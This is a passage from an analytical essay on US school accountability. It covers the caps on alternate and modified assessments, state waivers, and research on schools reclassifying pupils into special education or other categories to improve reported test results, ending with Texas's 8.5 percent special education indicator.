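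A random draw would have been harsher than the Texas procedure, which left two schools meeting AYP every time. In the first case, two schools would meet AYP only if both lost passes came from the same school, which has a probability of 3 in 11, or 27 percent. Otherwise two schools would lose one pass each and only one would meet AYP. In the second case, B and C would both meet AYP only if A lost both passes, which has a probability of 1 in 11.

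The agency said it aimed to maximise the number of schools that met AYP, but the published steps could fail to do so. If the top-ranked school had eight passes and needed all eight, it would take eight of the ten places. Two lower-ranked schools that needed four each would then both miss AYP, although both would have met it if the first school had been skipped.

Texas used a random draw to choose which passes on the alternate assessment counted under the 1 percent cap. Unused places under that cap raised the limit for modified passes, which could make it unnecessary to choose among those. For example, a district with 500 pupils had five places for alternate passes and ten for modified passes. If it used only three of the five, its limit for modified passes rose to twelve, and a district with twelve modified passes could count them all.

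Texas told districts that exceeding either cap carried no penalty except possibly missing AYP. A district with high scores on the ordinary test could therefore ignore the caps. Few districts probably had scores that high by 2012, because the AYP targets had risen to 87 percent in reading and 83 percent in mathematics.

In 2013 the Department proposed ending modified assessments. By March 2014 it had agreed to relax other parts of the law for 42 states, on condition that they moved pupils taking these assessments back to tests with grade-level standards by 2014–15. It later withdrew the rules that allowed modified assessments. Studies that follow individual pupils could show how far schools had used the modified test to gain passes.

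### From counting passes to counting pupils

In the Every Student Succeeds Act of 2015, Congress replaced the cap on counted passes with a cap on the share of pupils who take the test, effective in 2017–18. The cap stayed at 1 percent but became stricter. Under the 2003 rule, a district could give the test to 150 of 10,000 pupils and count 100 passes. A state with the same proportions today would exceed the cap, with 1.5 percent of its pupils taking the test.

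The new cap also acts on districts and states rather than schools. The old cap reduced a school's benefit from moving a pupil to the alternate test, whereas the new one doesn't limit how many of the school's passing scores count. A district that expects to exceed 1.0 percent must send its state a written justification, which the state publishes, and the state must supervise the district. The new rule thus discourages placements mainly through paperwork and scrutiny, and the federal government deals with the state, not the school.

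A state that expects to exceed the cap can ask for a one-year waiver in each subject. *Requirements to Request a Waiver or Waiver Extension* (Rooney and Cantrell, 2025) sets out the conditions for 2025–26. The state must have tested at least 95 percent of all pupils and 95 percent of pupils with disabilities in the previous year. It must have reduced the share of pupils taking the alternate assessment, and states far above the cap must show larger reductions than states near it. It must also publish a plan for getting below 1.0 percent and confirm that districts over the cap are following its criteria.

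The 95 percent condition prevents a state from lowering its alternate rate by leaving disabled pupils untested. It can also block a waiver when the alternate rate is not the main problem. California's rates were only about a tenth of a percentage point over the cap, but the state was refused a waiver for three school years in a row because it had tested too few pupils, according to the Advocacy Institute's *Status of State-level Waivers to Exceed the One Percent Cap* (2024). The U.S. Department of Education (2026) refused California again in January 2026.

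Waivers became much harder to get. The Advocacy Institute counts 23 approvals for 2017–18, the first year of the cap. It counts 22 approvals and 5 refusals for 2021–22, and 9 approvals and 14 refusals for 2022–23. Several states lost their waivers in 2022–23 because their rates had not fallen enough since 2018–19.

Over the same period, rates fell in much of the country. Rooney and Cantrell report that the number of states above 1.3 percent in mathematics dropped from 16 to 9 after the cap took effect, while the number below 1.0 percent doubled. Reading followed a similar pattern. Connecticut's mathematics rate, for example, fell from 1.51 percent in 2017–18 to 1.12 percent in 2021–22.

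### Four states in 2025 and 2026

The national trend hides states that moved in opposite directions.

| State and subject | 2017–18 | 2024–25 | Federal response in early 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rhode Island, mathematics | 1.33% | 1.24% | Waiver granted |
| Maryland, mathematics | 1.12% | 1.13% | Warning letter |
| Kentucky, mathematics | 1.13% | 1.26% | Waiver refused, condition placed on grant |
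| North Carolina, science | 1.13% | 1.00% | Waiver granted |

Rhode Island's progress was larger than its rate suggests. The number of pupils taking the alternate mathematics test fell 13 percent, from 997 in 2017–18 to 867 in 2024–25, according to state figures that the U.S. Department of Education (2026) published with its approval. But the state also tested about 5,300 fewer pupils overall. Had that total stayed the same, the 867 pupils would have been 1.15 percent of those tested instead of 1.24 percent. To meet the cap with its current total, Rhode Island would have to move another 169 pupils off the alternate test.

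The state introduced new eligibility criteria for the alternate assessment and required everyone involved in the eligibility decision, including school psychologists and principals, to take an online course. By late 2025, 1,172 people had passed it, whereas the earlier training had reached only about 375 classroom teachers. Officials also found more than 100 pupils taking the alternate assessment whose main recorded disability, such as a speech impairment or a learning disability, probably did not fit the criteria. They asked the districts with the highest or rising rates to review those pupils first, and planned to check pupils who had moved to the alternate assessment after receiving a score on the ordinary one.

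Maryland has made almost no progress. The Banner, a local news outlet, reported that about 5,200 pupils took the alternate assessment in 2025 and that federal officials warned the state in March 2026 about its rising rate. It also found that schools had already judged about 1,660 children in pre-kindergarten through second grade eligible for it. These children do not appear in the capped figure, because standardised testing starts in third grade, but the decision shapes what they learn. Maryland normally expects third graders to tell the time to the nearest minute, but it expects those on the alternate standards only to read the hour on a digital clock. Pupils who stay on those standards typically leave school with a certificate instead of a diploma.

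Kristi Maeng's school recommended such a programme for her five-year-old son, who has Down syndrome. She accepted, but wondered why she had to decide so early. The state superintendent has proposed that districts wait until a child is preparing for third grade. Montgomery County, Maryland's largest district, identifies young children disproportionately often. Its leaders say that early identification brings specialised help sooner, and that the district's many special programmes attract families who need them.

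Kentucky's rate has risen every year since 2020–21. The U.S. Department of Education (2026) refused the state's request in February 2026 and attached a condition to the state's main federal grant for disadvantaged pupils. To have the condition removed, Kentucky must publish a new plan and show that its rate is falling. The Kentucky Department of Education (2026) applied again in August and estimated that the rate had risen to 1.32 percent in 2025–26.

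Kentucky's request also lists the most common problems regional specialists found when they reviewed pupils' files, including missing evidence, decisions based on a disability label or a cognitive score, and confusion about what counts as "extensive direct instruction." That phrase is close to the wording of the federal regulation, so some of the state's excess may reflect honest uncertainty about the definition. Nineteen districts declined the specialists' help, and nine of them were above 1.0 percent.

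From 2026–27, Kentucky will include the percentage of tested pupils who take the alternate assessment in the scores it uses to decide which districts to monitor. A district gets no points up to 1.0 percent, one point from 1.01 to 1.25 percent, two from 1.26 to 1.74 percent and three from 1.75 percent. In a district that tests 2,000 pupils, the 21st, 26th and 35th pupils on the alternate assessment each add a point. If districts respond to the score, totals in districts of this size should start to cluster at 20, 25 and 34.

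Maher, Howard and Hudgens (2025), in *1.0 Percent Extension Waiver Request Denied*, told North Carolina districts that the federal government had refused the state a waiver because participation in mathematics and science had gone up in a single year, 2023–24. The state responded with targeted monitoring of districts over the cap. A year later the U.S. Department of Education (2026) granted a waiver and congratulated the state on reducing its science rate to 1.00 percent.

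The state's own figures give a higher rate. *Justification Required for Exceeding 1.0 Percent Participation in the Alternate Assessment* (Maher, Mbella and Hudgens, 2026) lists 2,579 alternate tests among 231,870 pupils in grades 5 and 8, and 1,052 among 107,509 in grade 11, or 1.07 percent overall. The federal and state figures may cover slightly different groups of pupils, but a difference of this size matters when a state is so close to the 1.0 percent cap.

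North Carolina's criteria forbid a team from basing its choice of assessment on the "impact of student scores on the accountability program" or on expected poor performance on the general test. But a district that expects too many of its teams to choose the alternate assessment must complete a form signed by its superintendent. Teams may therefore feel pressure to limit the total even though they are supposed to ignore it.

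### Better decisions or a lower number

A falling rate could mean that teams are correcting old mistakes or that they are denying the test to children who need it. The file reviews partly support the first explanation. A speech impairment alone is not a significant cognitive disability, and a file without evidence cannot justify a placement. If Rhode Island's 100 doubtful cases were all errors, correcting them would remove more than half of the state's excess over the cap.

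However, specialists in Rhode Island and Kentucky review only the files of pupils who are already on the alternate assessment. They can find a child who should not be there, but not one who takes the ordinary test, understands almost none of it and should have been on the alternate one. Checking only for excess placements will tend to lower the alternate assessment rate whether or not it improves decisions overall.

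Federal officials also judge success mainly by the rate. Rooney and Cantrell call the national decline a "marked improvement" but give no figures on how many placements were right before or after. The scores of pupils who moved back to the ordinary test would be more convincing evidence. If most of them can answer a fair share of the questions, the earlier placements were probably too cautious. If most score no better than chance, teams may have moved too many pupils back. Reviewers could also judge a mixed sample of files without knowing which test each pupil had taken or whether the district was over the cap.

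Rhode Island showed districts how many pupils would take the alternate test if they were at exactly 1.0 percent. Officials called the number a "gauge", not a goal, and advised that exceeding it by fewer than five pupils might not indicate a problem, while exceeding it by more than ten probably did. Two of the five districts that had been above 2 percent then fell to just above 1 percent, roughly halving their placements. The new criteria and training may have exposed many bad decisions, but staff may also have treated the gauge as a target, a risk that Texas had already run with its 8.5 percent indicator for special education enrolment.

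### Does 1 percent fit everyone?

Districts most often defend their high rates by saying that they have more pupils with severe disabilities. In the justifications published with Rhode Island's waiver, Cumberland cites its specialised programmes, Middletown cites military families who move in and out, and Jamestown cites its small size. In Cumberland, 2.1 percent of pupils took the alternate mathematics test in 2023–24. The members of the public who commented on the state's request all supported it, but many questioned the eligibility process and whether 1.0 percent was a valid maximum.

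The objection is right for small districts. Suppose exactly 1 percent of children everywhere have a qualifying disability, and a district tests 300 pupils. It should have three such pupils on average, but by chance it will have four or more about 35 percent of the time, which puts it over the cap even if every placement is correct.

Chance cannot explain why a state exceeds the 1 percent cap. North Carolina gave about 800,000 mathematics tests, and with that many, chance would move the rate by only about a hundredth of a percentage point. A state at 1.1 percent must either have a larger share of children with severe disabilities than the cap assumes or define the category more broadly. Both are possible, since the original 1 percent was an estimate of a national average and states write their own definitions. Kentucky's rise from 1.10 to an estimated 1.32 percent in five years is harder to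 defend this way, because the true share of children with the most severe disabilities would have had to grow by a fifth.

The Department's 2005 guidance accepted that factors beyond a state's control could push its numbers above the national average, and at that time a state could ask for a slightly higher cap. The present waiver is stricter because a state must reduce its rate to qualify. A state whose correct rate is 1.2 percent can get a waiver while it is still removing mistaken placements. Once it has removed them all, it can keep qualifying only by taking children off the alternate assessment who belong on it.

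## Studies that track pupils between categories

School records can show which children changed category and what their schools stood to gain, which a state's total can't. Researchers have mostly used these records to study categories that exclude a pupil's score from the school's results entirely, as some categories did in Florida, Texas and Chicago in the 1990s. Those exclusions had no cap, so they resemble the version of the ten-pupil model in which a school moves every pupil whose move would benefit it.

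### Taking a score out of the count

In 1996–97 Florida introduced a state test to identify weak schools. Pupils with speech or language impairments had to take it, but the state ignored the scores of pupils with most other disabilities, including learning disabilities. A school could therefore raise its average by getting a poor reader diagnosed with a learning disability.

In *Accountability, Ability and Disability*, Figlio and Getzler (2002) used the records of six large Florida districts from 1991–92 to 1998–99, from kindergarten to eighth grade. They compared each pupil's classification across years, which removes the effect of any lasting trait that makes a diagnosis more likely. In the simplest version of this comparison, introducing the test raised a pupil's chance of having an excluded label by 5.6 percentage points.

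That figure is almost certainly too high, because diagnoses were already increasing. The share of pupils with an excluded label rose from 7.3 to 8.8 percent before the test and reached 10.8 percent by 1998–99. When Figlio and Getzler allowed for a steady upward trend, the effect on better-off pupils fell from 3.6 points to 1 point, but the effect on pupils poor enough for free school lunches was still 4.9 points. The effect on these poorer pupils was 2.8 points in an estimate for two districts that used separate trends for rich and poor. Even this lower estimate slightly exceeds the 2.6-point rise among poor pupils after the test began, so the size of the effect is doubtful.

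The timing is more convincing, because fourth grade was the first year in which this test counted for schools. Before the test existed, 3.3 percent of poor third graders without an excluded label had one by fourth grade. Afterwards, 3.8 percent did. Figlio and Getzler found no clear change among poor children at the other elementary grades they compared, or among better-off children at any grade. A general rise in diagnosis would be unlikely to affect only poor children entering fourth grade.

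They also looked at which pupils with an existing disability label switched between the learning disability category, which excluded their scores, and a category that didn't. After 1996, low scorers became more likely to switch into the category that excluded their scores. Few pupils switched, but a switch between categories is closer to pure reclassification than a new diagnosis is.

The study's main weakness is that all six districts got the test in the same year, so none of them shows what would have happened without it. Comparing states might help, but when Hanushek and Raymond did so in 2005, they found no link between strong accountability policies and special education rates after accounting for each state's own trend.

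In the 1990s Texas sorted schools into four ratings, mainly by pass rates. A school had to reach the standard overall, among its poor pupils and in each ethnic group of sufficient size. Scores did not count for pupils who were in special education, took the test in Spanish or had arrived in the district after October, and absent pupils had no score. On average these exemptions covered a quarter of pupils. Suppose 68 of a school's 100 pupils would pass and the standard is 70 percent. If the school exempts three who would fail, its pass rate becomes 68 out of 97, or 70.1 percent.

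Cullen and Reback (2006), in *Tinkering Toward Accolades*, predicted which ethnic groups would miss the standard and keep their school from a higher rating. They then compared changes in those groups' exemptions with changes for other groups in the same school and year. A new head teacher or a bigger special education budget would tend to affect every group, so neither can easily explain a difference between them. Exemptions grew by 0.6 percentage points more in the groups predicted to hold down the rating. When they also allowed each group in each school its own trend, the difference was 1.7 points. It was larger for Hispanic pupils (2.3 points) and Black pupils (3.9 points), and they found no sign of it for white pupils.

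Cullen and Reback also calculated how much a few more exemptions would improve each school's chance of a higher rating. Slightly less than half of schools increased their exemptions in a typical year. A school was 3.4 percentage points more likely to do so if the benefit had grown since the year before and it was aiming at the same rating. Most of the response came from special education placements and absences. A bigger benefit made an increase more likely but did not make it larger, which is consistent with schools being able to move only a few pupils a year. Cullen and Reback call the amount of strategic behaviour moderate.

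Predicting pass rates from the previous year's scores may exaggerate the result for ethnic groups. If a group happened to have few exemptions that year, more of its weak pupils sat the test, which lowered its predicted pass rate, and its exemptions would probably have risen the next year anyway. Cullen and Reback control for the share of each group with failing scores, which should reduce this problem but may not eliminate it.

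From 1996, Chicago put an elementary school on probation if fewer than 15 percent of its pupils read at the national norm, and the school had to reach 20 percent to get off probation. The city left pupils in special education out of the calculation. A school where 17 of 100 pupils read at the norm could therefore reach 20 percent by placing 15 weak readers in special education, since 17 is 20 percent of the remaining 85.

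The economist Brian Jacob compared weak and strong pupils in weak and strong Chicago schools before and after the policy. The review *Assessments in Education* (2022) cites his 2005 paper as evidence that schools used special needs programmes to keep scores out of the accountability system. Cohen (2007), in *Causes and Consequences of Special Education Placement*, built on this work with the records of about 127,000 thirteen-year-olds. She gave each school an incentive score. The score was 1 for schools where 17.5 percent of pupils had read at the norm in 1996, and it fell steadily to 0 for schools at 0 or 35 percent. The number of Chicago pupils in special education grew by less than 1,000 in the three years before the policy and by nearly 10,000 in the next three.

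Growth was fastest near the threshold. The chance of being in special education rose by 4.8 percentage points more in a school with an incentive score of 1 than in a school with a score of 0. The difference was 11 points for pupils in the bottom tenth for reading, and there was no difference for average readers. Before 1996, the incentive score did not predict placements. Placements for physical disabilities, a category that is hard to apply loosely, did not respond to the incentive. Placements of Hispanic pupils did not respond either. Cohen suggests this is because schools could already exclude the scores of most bilingual pupils, so they gained little by labeling them disabled.

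The best innocent explanation for these patterns is that schools under pressure over reading watched their worst readers more closely and found real problems. That could explain the concentration among weak readers in schools near the threshold, but it less easily explains the result for Hispanic pupils.

### When the label is expensive

Florida's school grading system later made it possible to test whether schools avoid a label that costs them more. From 1999 the state graded schools from A to F and offered vouchers to leave to all pupils at any school that received two Fs in four years. The state excluded from the grades the scores of pupils in most disability categories and of pupils who had spent less than two years in a programme for English learners.

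Chakrabarti (2011), in *Vouchers, Responses, and the Test-Taking Population*, studied schools that had missed the minimum in both reading and mathematics in 1999. These schools got a D if at least half their pupils reached the required writing score, and an F if fewer did. Pupils had sat the tests before the state announced the programme, so the schools could not have aimed for the cutoff. Schools just below it should therefore have resembled schools just above it in everything except the F and the threat of vouchers. Economists call this comparison a *regression discontinuity*. Chakrabarti checked that the two groups had similar pupils, and similar numbers of pupils in each category, beforehand.

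In the first year, the F schools put more third and fourth graders into the excluded language category. The increases equaled 0.36 percent of the whole school's pupils in third grade and 0.31 percent in fourth, or about two more children in each grade at a school of 600. Third graders didn't take the test, but they would take it the next year, and the label would still exclude them. There was no increase in second grade, and no sign of new reclassification in the second or third year.

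Chakrabarti found no such response in special education, even when she looked separately at learning and emotional disabilities, where diagnosis involves the most judgement. She attributes this to the difficulty and expense of classifying a pupil as disabled. Parents and specialists had to agree to the label, and the school then had to provide services. The pupil also became eligible for a McKay scholarship, a separate voucher that let any disabled child move to another school and take the funding along.

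The contrast is informative because an F school gained as much from excluding a weak reader through one label as through the other. If the F had merely led staff to look harder for struggling children, disability diagnoses should have risen too. Figlio and Getzler had found schools in the same state using disability labels a few years earlier, before the McKay scholarship existed. Together the two studies suggest that schools respond to a label's costs as well as its benefits, as the cost-benefit model predicts.

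The role of the voucher is less certain. Florida created the McKay scholarship in 1999 but did not fully implement it until 2000–01, after the language category had grown. Before then, schools may have been anticipating the voucher, or the paperwork and services may have been enough to deter them from classifying pupils as disabled. Chakrabarti also had language figures for each grade but disability figures only for whole schools, and two or three extra diagnoses in one grade would be hard to see in a school's total. She had no records of individual pupils, so she can't tell which children the schools relabelled. The D schools also had reason to worry about getting an F, and she estimates that correcting for this would raise the effects by about a fifth.

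### Moving to an easier test

No Child Left Behind's testing requirement prevented most exclusion of pupils from tests. Schools could still choose an easier test, and from 2007 their options included the modified assessment, with its 2 percent cap on counted passes.

Cho and Kingston (2011), in *Capturing Implicit Policy From NCLB Test Type Assignments of Students With Disabilities*, traced pupils in one Midwestern state who took the modified test in 2009. They checked which test each pupil had taken in 2008, in third to fifth grade, and whether the pupil had passed.

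| Test taken in 2008 | Pupils | Passed it in 2008 | Passed the modified test in 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading: general | 864 | 176 (20.4%) | 787 (91.1%) |
| Reading: modified | 2,338 | 1,929 (82.5%) | 2,009 (85.9%) |
| Reading: alternate | 54 | 47 (87.0%) | 33 (61.1%) |
| Mathematics: general | 815 | 171 (21.0%) | 714 (87.6%) |
| Mathematics: modified | 1,874 | 1,444 (77.1%) | 1,366 (72.9%) |
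| Mathematics: alternate | 42 | 38 (90.5%) | 17 (40.5%) |

Moving the 176 pupils who had passed the general reading test is hard to reconcile with the rule that a pupil must be unlikely to reach grade level within the year, or with the state's flowchart for IEP teams, which asked whether the child was several years behind. Cho and Kingston suggest that a child might have barely passed, or done badly on other tests during the year, but it's unlikely that one in five of the pupils moved from the general test had such a good reason. They also suggest that teachers may have been under pressure over AYP, or expected too little of disabled children.

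But these 176 pupils are poor evidence of gaming. A school gains almost nothing by moving a child who would pass the general test again, and if the district is near its cap, the move wastes a place. A school might move such a child in case the child did badly on the day, but confusion about the criteria seems at least as likely an explanation.

A strategic school would want to move pupils who had failed the general test to the modified test. Of the 688 such pupils in reading, 614 (89.2 percent) passed the modified test a year later, as did 550 of 644 (85.4 percent) in mathematics. These results added greatly to the number of passes, but an honest team would have produced much the same pattern, because the government had created the modified test for children who failed the general one. The sample contains only pupils who took the modified test in 2009, so it does not show how many pupils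 failed in 2008, stayed on the general test and passed in 2009. That figure is needed to separate the effect of easier questions from real progress.

For a similar reason, the study doesn't isolate the cap's effect. The same 2 percent limit applied in both years, and Cho and Kingston did not compare districts that had filled their allowance with districts that had places left. They also had no access to the pupils' individualized education programs, where a team would have recorded its reasons.

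The few children who moved from the alternate assessment took a harder test, and their schools lost passes as a result. In reading, the number of passes fell from 47 to 33. The most common disability in this group was a learning disability, which raises the question of why these children had been on the alternate assessment. Some of the moves probably corrected earlier misplacements, even though they reduced the number of passes.

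### California's modified test

California introduced its modified test in 2008 for pupils in grades 3 to 5 and extended it to grade 11 by 2011. The modified test had shorter reading passages, fewer answer choices and more pictures than the ordinary test. Pupils in special education could take it if they had scored in one of the two lowest bands on the ordinary test the year before and their IEP team agreed.

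State officials had promised that the simplified test would affect no more than 2 percent of tested pupils. By 2011 about 184,000 pupils were taking it, which was 4.4 percent of the tests given in the grades it covered and more than 40 percent of pupils in special education. *Growing use of simplified test inflates some California schools' scores* (Reese and Gutierrez, 2011) gives rounder figures of almost 200,000 pupils against a guideline of about 100,000. Part of the growth came from extending the test to more grades, but the number of pupils taking it in grades 3 to 5 alone rose from 38,578 to 70,591 in three years. The growth did not break the federal cap, which applied only to passing scores.

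California published the percentage of pupils taking the ordinary test who were proficient. Doug McRae, a retired executive who had overseen the design of standardised tests, noticed that this percentage rose when weak pupils moved to the modified test, because they were no longer counted. In *Blah Results Despite Fudge Factor*, McRae (2011) added them back to the total as pupils who had not passed and recalculated each year's gain, averaged over English and mathematics.

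| Year | Pupils on the modified English test | Published gain in points | McRae's adjusted gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 38,578 | 2.50 | 2.00 |
| 2009 | 101,236 | 4.25 | 3.35 |
| 2010 | 139,010 | 2.45 | 2.00 |
| 2011 | 183,951 | 2.05 | 1.60 |
| Total | | 11.25 | 8.95 |

By this estimate, 2.3 points of the published gain came from the change in who took the test. McRae calls this 26 percent inflation because 2.3 is 26 percent of the adjusted gain, though it is about a fifth of the published gain. Reese and Gutierrez did their own calculation for the Sacramento Bee and got about 25 percent.

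McRae's method assumes that every pupil who took the modified test would have failed the ordinary one. Suppose 500 of 1,000 pupils would pass the ordinary test, and 50 pupils move to the modified test. If all 50 would have failed, the published pass rate rises from 50 to 52.6 percent, and McRae's adjustment correctly returns it to 50. If ten of them would have passed, the published rate is 51.6 percent, and his adjustment lowers it to 49, which is too low. California's eligibility rule made such pupils rarer, but some children who score in a low band one year pass the next, so his estimate of 2.3 points is best treated as an upper estimate. It measures only the effect of moving pupils on the published figures, whatever the reasons for moving them.

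Also, yearly gains are inflated only while the share of pupils taking the modified test keeps growing. If that share stayed the same, the published level would still be too high, but the gains would be about right.

San Diego's school district thought the effect there was small, and an official expected "some minor adjustment" at most. Alpert, a reporter at Voice of San Diego, found that the number of district pupils taking the modified English test had grown from 206 to 4,605 in four years. In the last of those years, their share of pupils in eligible grades rose from 4.9 to 5.8 percent, while the district's proficiency rate in English rose by 2.5 points. If about half of all pupils were proficient, McRae's method would attribute about half a point of that gain to the modified test. This is a fifth of the gain, similar to the share in the state as a whole.

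The 2 percent cap did nothing to prevent this, because it applied only to the federal AYP calculation. Neither the published percentages for the ordinary test nor California's own school rating, the Academic Performance Index, had a cap. The index gave full credit for modified scores despite the lower standard, and McRae estimated in 2010 that this inflated its gains in elementary and middle schools by roughly 40 percent. A district that had used up its federal places could still improve both state figures by moving more pupils. California's numbers therefore can't show whether the cap restrained anyone, but they suggest that a cap on one figure is weak when moving pupils also improves other figures.

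McRae also found large differences between districts. Among the 53 he examined in 2010, some gave the modified test to more than 70 percent of their pupils in special education and others to less than 20 percent. Pupils' disabilities are unlikely to differ that much between districts, so local policy must have mattered. It is harder to say whether the aim was to raise scores or to spare children a test they would fail.

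Big Education Ape's *2012 STAR Results Mark Ninth Straight* (2012) reproduces a press release in which the state advised caution with school and district results, depending on how many pupils took the modified test. McRae complained that officials ignored the same caution when they announced statewide gains.

### Changing a pupil's group

A school can also change which subgroup a pupil is counted in. At Will C. Wood Middle School in Sacramento, 100 pupils counted as African American in 2007, and their mathematics scores were too low for the school to make AYP. A group of fewer than 100 would not have been judged separately. The principal went through the files and found four pupils whose enrolment forms gave no race or a mixed one. After asking for and getting the families' permission, staff reclassified two of the pupils as white and two as American Indian. This reduced the group to 96,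 and the school made AYP.

Rosenhall and Reese (2008), in *Schools reclassify students, pass test under federal law*, told this story in the Sacramento Bee after analysing two years of data for about 6,000 California schools. The state let schools correct pupils' details each August, once they had seen the results. Eighty schools went from failing to passing after making changes:

| Change that let the school pass | Schools |
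|---|---|
| English learner status | 50 |
| Race | 12 |
| A whole group became too small to judge | 11 |
| Disability or low-income status | 7 |

The 80 schools reclassified 985 pupils. Another 815 pupils' scores stopped counting in a subgroup because the group had become too small.

Some of the changes clearly corrected errors. One elementary school had excluded a boy's score because its records showed he had lived in the country for less than a year, but the principal knew he had been there longer. Correcting the record added one high scorer to the Latino group and raised its pass rate in English from 24.1 to 25.4 percent, above the target of 24.4. At Luther Burbank High School, the number of English learners fell from 289 to 275, and their pass rate rose from 19 to 22.5 percent, against a target of 22.3. Burbank's principal said that most of the corrections concerned Hmong refugees whom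 the school had placed in the wrong grade and children whose home language had been overlooked by clerks.

Another 33 schools went from passing to failing after their changes. A school that has just failed has more reason to search its files for errors than one that has passed, so the gap between 80 and 33 cannot be read as the number of dishonest corrections. If only failing schools looked for errors, every correction could be true and most would still help the school that made it. The state could not tell honest corrections from dishonest ones because it left the checking to a contractor that did very little of it.

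This is weak evidence about the minimum group size. Only 11 of the 6,000 schools passed because a group dropped below the minimum, and the principal of at least one gave an ordinary explanation, that a few pupils had become fluent in English before the test and the paperwork was late. The exclusions that Olson and Jacobson reported needed no relabelling, because the states' own minimums were enough to cause them. In their calculations for Texas, Cullen and Reback account for exemptions that push a group below the minimum, but they don't report that effect separately.

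Kane and Staiger (2003) argued that subgroup rules are counterproductive in any system that judges schools by test scores. Figlio and Getzler expected a different abuse under No Child Left Behind, in which a school might diagnose able children with mild dyslexia to raise the pass rate of its pupils with disabilities. Some of the seven California schools that gained from changes in pupils' disability or low-income status could have done this, but seven schools in two years is not many.

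### Children who needed the label

A child may benefit from a diagnosis even if the school made it for the wrong reason. Figlio and Getzler concede that if too few pupils were getting special education before, some of those whom schools reclassified may have been better off. That is plausible, because diagnosis was unreliable. Cohen cites a study of Indiana in which fewer than a third of pupils treated for a learning disability met the state's criteria. After the state clarified the criteria and trained its staff, the share was still below two-thirds. Researchers have also found many children who should have had help and didn't get it.

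In Cohen's Chicago records, pupils in the bottom tenth for reading were 11 percentage points more likely to be in special education after 1996 if their school was close to the probation line. They were also about 4 points less likely to drop out of high school, compared with a usual rate of 46 percent, and missed about two fewer days a semester. If special education alone caused the fall in dropouts, there were roughly four fewer dropouts for every eleven extra placements.

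That would be a very large benefit, but the estimates are imprecise. About half of Cohen's dropout estimates are statistically significant, and the results for school grades are inconclusive. Special education can also make it easier to graduate, so staying in school does not prove that these pupils learned more. Cohen also checked whether schools near the line had given their weakest readers more help of every kind. Those pupils' reading scores had not improved, which makes that explanation less likely.

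Supporters of California's modified test made a similar case. Kristin Wright, who chaired the state board's special education advisory committee and had a child with special needs, told the Bee that the test was "like a sigh of relief" for children who found the ordinary one overwhelming. Other advocates said a cap on the number who could take it demoralised teachers and pupils. McRae agreed that the test helped some children but thought many who took it could have managed the ordinary one and needed to be pushed.

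Pupils receive no services as a result of having their recorded race changed. Robbinceta Harris, whose son was one of the Black pupils at Will C. Wood, said if the school had done it properly, someone from outside would have come in to ask why the children weren't passing. The school did offer free after-hours tutoring, which about 100 pupils a day attended, but it avoided the scrutiny the law would have brought.

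Even where a label brings a pupil help, it may leave less for others. Many states limit the number of pupils per special education teacher, so Figlio and Getzler warn that a strategic placement can take a place from a pupil who needs it more. Teaching a pupil in special education also cost nearly twice as much on average as teaching one outside it. Cohen thought the loss to other pupils in Chicago was probably small, but she had no school budgets to measure it with.

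## What followed when a ceiling was introduced: Texas and England

In 2004 Texas began scoring school districts on the share of their pupils in special education and gave its best score to districts at or below 8.5 percent. Ten years later, England limited how many vocational qualifications could count for each pupil in its published school tables. Both limits applied to a whole school system at once, and researchers in both places followed the affected pupils for years.

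### The 8.5 percent indicator

After an unexpected budget cut in 2003, Texas legislators discussed ways to contain the cost of special education, including a cap on enrolment. The Texas Education Agency then included special education enrolment in a new monitoring system that rated every district each year, as Ballis and Heath (2021) describe in *The Long-Run Impacts of Special Education*. Only 9 percent of districts met the new enrolment standard at the start, whereas about 99 percent met or nearly met the standards for disabled pupils' behaviour and test results.

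The agency divided the number of pupils in special education by the number enrolled, leaving out a few groups such as children in hospital classes. The Texas Education Agency's *Performance-Based Monitoring Analysis System 2016 Manual* (2016) lists four levels:

| Share of pupils in special education | Performance level |
|---|---|
| 0 to 8.5% | 0 (best) |
| 8.6 to 11.0% | 1 |
| 11.1 to 15.0% | 2 |
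| 15.1% or more | 3 (worst) |

In a district of 1,000 pupils, the 86th pupil in special education moved the district from level 0 to level 1. The agency scored only districts with at least 30 such pupils, so a district of 300 could have 29 in special education, or 9.7 percent, and get no score. The scale had no penalty for finding too few disabled children, and a district at 4 percent got the same 0 as one at 8.5 percent. Yet a note on the same page reminded districts that they had to identify and serve every disabled child who needed special education.

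According to the U.S. Department of Education (2018), the number of Texas pupils receiving special education fell from 509,401 in 2003–04 to 477,281 in 2016–17, although total enrolment rose by more than a million. Had the share stayed at its 2003–04 level, about 153,000 more pupils would have received it in 2016–17. In the monitoring system's own figures, the rate fell from 11.6 percent in 2004 to 8.6 percent in 2016. Ballis and Heath report a steeper fall, from 13 to 8.5 percent, and put the reduction at 225,000 pupils a year, which is hard to reconcile with the federal counts.

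### An indicator or a cap?

State officials have always denied that 8.5 percent was a cap. They told federal monitors that only level 3 had ever triggered an intervention by itself, and that level 2 mattered only if a district also did badly on other indicators. Community Impact's *TEA slowly working to remove special education indicator* (2017) quotes a deputy commissioner who called it "entirely false" that the agency had fined districts, visited them or made them hire consultants for exceeding 8.5 percent. By this account, a district at 10 percent faced almost no risk of intervention.

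The indicator was formally a threshold, but many districts treated it as a *participation cap* and acted as if they risked a good deal by exceeding it. The U.S. Department of Education's *Texas Part B 2017 Monitoring Visit Letter* describes one district that wrote a corrective action plan in 2009–10 because its special education rate was over 8.5 percent. The district promised to shrink its special education population by 4 to 6 percent. Its rate fell from 15.3 percent in 2005 to 10 percent by 2012. In another district, the superintendent told the monitors that he "leans on the administrators" when the numbers are too high because the school board leans on him. That district's rate fell from 12.5 percent in 2005 to 7.8 percent in 2016. Ballis and Heath found strong responses even among districts close to the target, which faced minimal sanctions.

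The state had another explanation for the decline. A federal law of 2004 encouraged schools to try intensive teaching, known as Response to Intervention, before concluding that a struggling reader had a learning disability. Swaby reports in *Texas denied thousands of students special ed services* that Texas officials repeatedly presented the falling numbers as a sign that this approach was working. Better teaching may account for some of the fall, but the law applied nationwide, and Texas ended up with the lowest special education rate in the country. Ballis and Heath also show that the rate was flat from 2000 to 2005, then dropped sharply, and that the districts furthest above 8.5 percent cut their rates the most.

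Swaby's interviews with more than a dozen former officials suggest that federal pressure also contributed. In the dispute over Texas's earlier test exemptions, the federal government had accused the state of putting too many weak pupils in special education to keep their scores out of school ratings. Some Texas educators concluded that they should have fewer pupils in special education. If this account is right, a federal limit on one kind of test result helped lead to a state limit on help for disabled children. Federal officials had also reviewed the monitoring system in 2006 and 2011, long before they objected to the indicator.

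### Where the pupils went

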